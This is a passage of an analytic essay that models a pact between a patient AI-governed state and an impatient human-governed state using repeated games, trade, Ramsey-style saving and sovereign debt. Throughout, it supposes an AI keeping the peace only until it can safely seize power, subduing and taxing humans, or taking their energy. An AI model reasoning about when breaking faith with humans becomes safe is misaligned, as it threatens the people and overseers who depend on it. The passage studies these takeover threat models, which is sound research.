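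Two advanced AIs might be able to solve this problem between themselves. In 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also produced the supplement, published work on programs that can read each other's code before playing a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. One program, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots always cooperate, even if their code is quite different. Humans can't read an AI's mind well enough to prove that it will cooperate. AI-governed states might therefore be able to make binding promises to one another, while H would have to rely on incentives.

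### What A would have to trust H with

A deal can also fail because A doubts that H will pay. A's patience would make it well suited to receiving late payments if it could rely on them. A payment of 10 that H promises in 20 years is worth about 3.6 to A today. If H elects a new government every four years and each has a 25% chance of repudiating the debt, the promise is worth about 0.85. A would then want to be paid sooner, or in something that H couldn't take back.

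A's assets in H's territory would be at risk too. A human creditor can sue in most countries, but an AI that the law doesn't recognise as a person can't own property or enforce a contract, and voters might not mind if their government confiscated its money. A small AI system that a company runs on its own servers may not even be able to tell whether an offer is real, because the company controls what it sees and could invent one to test its response. An AI that governed its own territory and had its own sources of information would be much harder to fool.

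There may also be only a short period in which both sides want a deal. While humans can still control an AI, they have little reason to offer it anything in return for restraint. Once it can safely take what it wants, they may have nothing to offer that it values more. If AI capabilities improve quickly, this period could end before the two sides reach a deal, however patient the AI is.

Legal rights could reassure A about its property and contracts, but they couldn't protect A from a government willing to change the law. That gives A another reason to care how far ahead H's leaders look.

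### Trade instead of promises

Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes giving AIs rights mainly to protect humans. Its model starts with humans and an AI of moderate power, roughly human-level, whose goals conflict. If neither attacks, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. An attack permanently disables the loser, so the parties can't repeat the game, and each does best by attacking, whatever the other does.

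Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects humans to shut it down. A treaty against attacks wouldn't help either, since a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein suggest giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. Humans and AIs could then make small trades, such as computing time for a vaccine, that a court can easily enforce. Each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 of them both have earned more than the 5,000 an attack would bring. Each side then has a reason to keep the peace even without a promise, because attacking would end all its later trades.

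This calculation ignores discounting. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just require more trades, but that is true only if the trades happen quickly enough. If each trade comes one period after the last, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − δ), which reaches 5,000 only if δ is at least 0.9994 per period. At A's yearly discount factor of 0.95, the two sides would need at least 84 trades a year. At 0.75 they would need 417, and at H's 0.2 they would need 1,334. Millions of people and AIs could easily trade that often, but H is again the less reliable side, since it needs 16 times as much trade as A to stay peaceful.

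Fear could also defeat the scheme. If each side expects the other to attack, attacking first is still the best response. When peace is worth just over 5,000, a 0.1% chance that the other side will attack makes attacking the better choice. When peace is worth 10,000, that chance has to reach about 83%. Trade must therefore be worth much more than an attack for either side to keep the peace despite some fear of the other. Patience helps because it raises the value that A puts on future trade.

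Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces violence among people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading have less conflict between the two groups today, and Israelis became more likely to vote for peace after researchers gave them a chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares. But the people in these studies still needed one another. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that the East India Company began in India by making deals with local factions, and not long afterwards it effectively ruled Bengal.

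A and H would have no common court, but they might not need one for small trades, because a trader who isn't paid can stop dealing with the other side. Trade could also support the pact itself. Suppose each side gains g a year from trade, and trade ends for good if either one grabs. If it ends at once, H keeps the pact as long as g is at least 1.2, the same as the smallest workable payment. If H can go on trading until the end of the year in which it grabs, g has to be at least 6, as with payment in advance. Unlike a payment, trade benefits both sides.

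Trade might restrain even an A that could break the pact safely. Permanent superiority is worth 5 a year to A and peace is worth 3 + g, so A would keep the pact at any discount factor if g were at least 2. This is one of the few answers to the waiting argument that doesn't depend on A's honesty. But it fails if A could subdue H and then tax it, as Thompson's AI does, because A would then keep part of what it gained from human work.

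It also fails if humans have nothing left to sell. Salib and Goldstein admit that the most powerful AIs may need nothing from humans, but they think human labour could remain useful long after AIs surpass humans at every task. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she is better off paying an accountant $300. Similarly, an AI might pay people to maintain its servers if its own computing time were more valuable for something else.

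Whether a patient AI would keep its promises depends on what it is short of. Humans don't need computer chips to live, so an AI short of chips could gain by hiring them. But humans do need energy, and an AI short of energy would have reason to take their supply if it could do the same work with less. Salib and Goldstein suggest in a footnote that humans might prolong peace with a "dead hand", a system that would destroy resources the AI wanted if it seized power. This deterrent wouldn't depend on the value of human labour, but an accident or a false alarm could destroy the resources that the pact was meant to protect.

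## Where the relationship drifts as the patient side accumulates

The payments in the running example leave H with 4.2 a year and A with 1.8, but the pact doesn't govern what either does with its income. A patient state would probably save more than an impatient one, and over several decades this could make A much richer than H. If wealth brings power, H would then lose its ability to retaliate, so A would have less reason to keep the pact.

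### Ramsey's conjecture

Suppose two states have equal fortunes that earn 5% a year. One reinvests the whole return and the other spends it. After a century the first state's fortune is about 131 times as large as the second's.

Frank Ramsey's *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928) shows what happens when families live for ever and each discounts the future at its own constant rate. Families whose discount rate is below the interest rate save, and their spending rises over time. Those whose rate is above it use up their capital and then borrow for as long as anyone will lend to them, in the simplest case until they can just stay alive after paying the interest. Society ends up divided into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". By bliss, Ramsey meant an income so high that more would bring no further enjoyment.

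Becker (1980) proved a formal version of the conjecture in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*. In the standard version, where households can't borrow against their future wages, the most patient household ends up with all the capital and the others live on their wages. The interest rate settles at that household's discount rate, which would be about 5.3% for A. A state with a discount factor of 0.75 would need an interest rate of at least 33% to save anything, and H would need 400%.

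The factor of 131 overstates how fast A itself would grow. If each doubling of consumption adds the same utility, a state living off its fortune spends a share 1 − δ of it each year. At 5% interest, A would spend almost exactly what its fortune earned. H would have about 4% of its fortune left after two years, and a state with a discount factor of 0.75 about 9% after ten. The gap would open because H spent its capital. At a 10% return, A's fortune would also grow about eightyfold in a century.

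Wages protect the impatient households in Becker's economy, but AI could remove that protection. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that once AI makes capital a true substitute for labour, nearly everything will eventually belong to those who are richest at that point, or to whichever of their heirs save and invest most. Wars, careless heirs and other shocks have broken up fortunes in the past, but they think such shocks could disappear in a more stable world.

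In *Machine intelligence and capital*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes how extremely patient investors would gradually come to hold most resources, but notes that such investors do not seem to dominate the world economy today. There is evidence for a milder version of this effect. Using large international surveys, Nieminen (2022) found in *Cross-country variation in patience, persistent current account imbalances* that countries with more patient people tend to run lasting trade and income surpluses and to accumulate foreign assets.

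Those surveys measured the population's patience, while the running example's δ_H of 0.2 describes a leader who may soon lose office. If H's citizens saved steadily, H could stay fairly rich under a succession of short-sighted governments. Bouché and Pakhnin's *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* adds a stream of newcomers who start with nothing, and finds that the less patient may then keep some of the capital, though even then the most patient own it all in some cases.

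### When patience changes with circumstances

Ramsey's result also needs each side's discount rate to stay constant. Choi, Mark and Sul (2008) modelled the United States and the rest of the world with discount factors that depend on conditions in each society. They required the differences between these factors to vanish in the long run so that a permanently patient country would not end up owning the world's wealth.

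*Intertemporal Hedging and Trade in Repeated Games with Recursive Utility* (Kochov and Song, 2022) studies repeated games in which a player's discount factor for the next period depends on what happened in this one. Suppose players become less patient when things go well for them, so that in the restraint game a player's discount factor is 0.5 after it grabs alone, 0.6 after mutual restraint, 0.8 after mutual grabbing and 0.9 after it holds back alone. Permanent mutual restraint then gives each player a total discounted value of 7.5. Taking turns to grab is worth about 9.1 to whoever goes first and 8.2 to the other. Both prefer taking turns because a player who has just grabbed cares little about the next year, when it must hold back, while the player who held back cares a lot about its coming turn.

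Under this assumption, the advantage keeps passing from one side to the other. Kochov and Song show that efficient play in a prisoner's dilemma eventually becomes turn-taking, except in extreme cases where one player defects forever. The players' incentives to stay in the arrangement also grow stronger over time.

The relationship drifts again under the opposite assumption, that players become more patient when things go well. Whoever gets ahead becomes more patient, so efficiency requires giving that player more of the later rewards, which makes it more patient still. But Kochov and Song (2020) point out in *Repeated Games with Endogenous Discounting* that two identical players can avoid this by sharing equally from the start. They then stay equally patient, and neither pulls ahead.

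Economists disagree about whether people become more or less patient as they get richer. Irving Fisher thought that present needs weigh more heavily on the poor, while Milton Friedman objected that this leads to unstable behaviour. Much of the later work on growth has assumed that the rich are less patient, partly because this gives a stable distribution of wealth, which is convenient for modelling but doesn't show that the assumption is true.

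Neither case gives much reason to expect the drift between A and H to stop. They start out unequal, so they lack the symmetry that protects identical players. For the drift to stop by itself, A would have to become less patient as it grew richer, or H more patient as it grew poorer. If an AI system's time preference comes from training, there is no obvious reason for it to change with wealth.

### Why impatience might survive

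*Evolving to the Impatience Trap* (Levine, Modica and colleagues, 2011) shows how H's impatience can survive, even though one might expect impatient states to lose out to patient ones. In its model, farmers invest in producing wheat, and sheriffs invest in the means to punish farmers who refuse to hand some over. The punishment comes one period after the refusal, so an impatient farmer gives it little weight, and the sheriff can't demand as much from him as from a patient one.

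In one version of the model, where output grows with the square root of investment, the sheriff's demand is proportional to the square of the farmer's discount factor, so a farmer with a factor of 0.5 pays a quarter of what a perfectly patient farmer pays. The impatient farmer also invests too little and loses a quarter of its net output, but it still ends up better off than the patient farmer if it meets sheriffs often enough.

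Children inherit their parents' patience, and sheriffs can infer it from how the parents behaved. Farming families therefore benefit from a record of impatience. Sheriffs evolve towards ever greater patience because patient sheriffs invest more in punishment. Levine and colleagues find that society would do better with patient farmers who invested properly and impatient sheriffs who didn't arm themselves.

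Like the farmers, H profits from its impatience, so it has little reason to build institutions that plan further ahead. We can learn little about wealth from the comparison, though, because the farmers in this model don't save from one round to the next. H could stay impatient and earn a good income each year while A bought up all the durable assets.

### How A becomes the weak link

In Ramsey's economy, only subsistence limits how poor the impatient become. The limit is higher in a self-enforcing pact, as it is in a cartel, because the patient state (A) must keep giving the impatient state (H) the minimum payoff it needs to stay in the pact. But that minimum depends on what H could gain by breaking the pact, and therefore on H's strength.

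Suppose A reinvests its 1.8 each year at 5%, as a state with a discount factor somewhat above 0.95 would, while H spends its 4.2. A's yearly income overtakes H's within 18 years. As A grows stronger, it gets more from mutual grabbing and H gets less. In the table, the other payoffs stay fixed, and mutual grabbing is assumed to yield a combined 2 a year throughout.

| A's payoff if both grab | H's payoff if both grab | Smallest payment H needs | Largest payment A will make |
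|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.12 | 1.42 |
| 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.85 |

As A grows stronger, H's demands hardly fall, because the losses from H's weakness come in later years that it barely values. But the most A will pay falls almost one for one with its gain in strength, because A values those years highly. Once A can get more than 1.8 a year from open grabbing, no payment satisfies both sides.

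H might also become less able to grab. If its payoff from grabbing alone fell to 3.5, it would no longer need payments to keep the pact, and the pact would depend entirely on A. The discount factor A needs to keep the pact rises from 0.5 at the start to 0.8 when its payoff from mutual grabbing reaches 2.5, and at 3 no discount factor is high enough. A's discount factor is 0.95, well above the initial threshold, so A would keep the pact until its payoff from mutual grabbing reached about 2.9.

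This is a slower version of the waiting argument, since A doesn't need a sudden breakthrough to reach the point where it can safely break the pact. H has little reason to resist while it still can, because a government with an annual discount factor of 0.75 gives a loss 20 years away a weight of about 0.3%, and one with a factor of 0.2 gives it practically none.

### Debts that H might repudiate

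In Ramsey's model, impatient families borrow to the limit, so the human-governed state would probably end up owing the AI-governed state money. Breaking the pact would then also let the human-governed state escape its debts, which makes a breach more tempting.

States have long borrowed abroad although no court can make them repay. One explanation is that a state that defaults loses its reputation and can't borrow again. *Sovereign Debt* (Bulow and Rogoff, 1989) argues that this isn't enough to support lending to small countries, because a country that defaults can still put money in foreign banks or buy insurance by paying in advance. At some date its debt will be about as large, relative to its future income, as it will ever be. If it defaults then, it can put part of what it would have repaid into foreign assets. These can protect it against bad years at least as well as the loans did,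 with money left over, so lenders who foresee the default won't lend.

Lenders can still rely on direct sanctions, such as interfering with the country's trade. Bulow and Rogoff show that the most a country can owe is then the present value of the penalties for default. They apply the same limit when default would set off a trade war, so the country can borrow no more than the trade war would cost it.

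A and H could similarly agree that default ends the pact. If A pays H the minimum of 1.2, H gains nothing by staying in the pact, so the threat of ending it can't secure any debt. To secure debt, A would have to raise its payment by 1 for every unit of interest H owed, so A would be funding the interest it received. If A paid 1.5, H would be willing to pay up to 0.3 a year in interest, enough to service a debt of 6 at 5%.

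Large debts are also worth less than their face value. In *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt*, Bulow and Rogoff describe the last units of a heavily indebted country's debt as nearly worthless, because a small reduction in the total barely changes what the country eventually pays. A might therefore hold large claims on H and collect little of what it is owed.

As A grew stronger, though, it could collect more. If it could impose sanctions that cost H 2 a year, the limit on H's debt at 5% interest would be about 40, and H would want to borrow that much. A's growing power would then add to the shift in wealth toward A.

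### Terms that might slow the drift

The two sides could agree to cap how much either may accumulate, but their rivalry is a prisoner's dilemma. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) describes this dilemma among households that expect whoever owns more capital to control a larger share of future AI labour. They all save more to get ahead, so they consume less without gaining any relative advantage. A cap on everyone's saving would benefit them all, but each would still gain by quietly exceeding it. If the two sides agreed to a cap, inspectors would find software and know-how especially hard to count.

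A bigger problem is that H would be the one enforcing the cap. If A broke it in a way that cost H 1 a year forever, starting in ten years, a government with a discount factor of 0.75 would value the whole loss at about 0.23 today, and H would value it at almost nothing. Neither would give up the pact's benefits to punish such a breach. A values the same stream at about 12, so it could also pay H to lift the cap.

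Trammell and Patel think a global, steeply progressive tax on capital is essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme, unless the rich become unusually generous. Between A and H, such a tax would amount to a larger payment from A, which A would pay only up to the limit in the table.

Another option is to fix each side's share of future resources in advance. The two sides then wouldn't have to bargain again as A grew stronger, but the pact would fail sooner, because the agreed share doesn't bind A once it can take more. With the payment fixed at 1.2, A would break the pact once mutual grabbing was worth more than about 1.63 a year to it, whereas an adjustable payment could keep A in the pact until grabbing was worth 1.8.

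H's claims could also be non-transferable, so that no government could sell them or borrow against them. This resembles the rule in Becker's economy that stops impatient households from borrowing against their future wages and so leaves them something to live on. *Ramsey Equilibrium with Liberal Borrowing* relaxes that rule by letting households borrow against two periods of future wages.

Both sides would want to get around such a ban. An income of 1 a year for ever is worth 0.25 to H, 3 to a government with a discount factor of 0.75 and 19 to A. At any price between 0.25 and 19, A and the H government of the day would both gain from a sale, while H's future citizens, who have no say in it, would lose. H's unreliability may protect them for a while, because A wouldn't pay much for an income that the next government could take back, but only until A was strong enough to enforce the sale.
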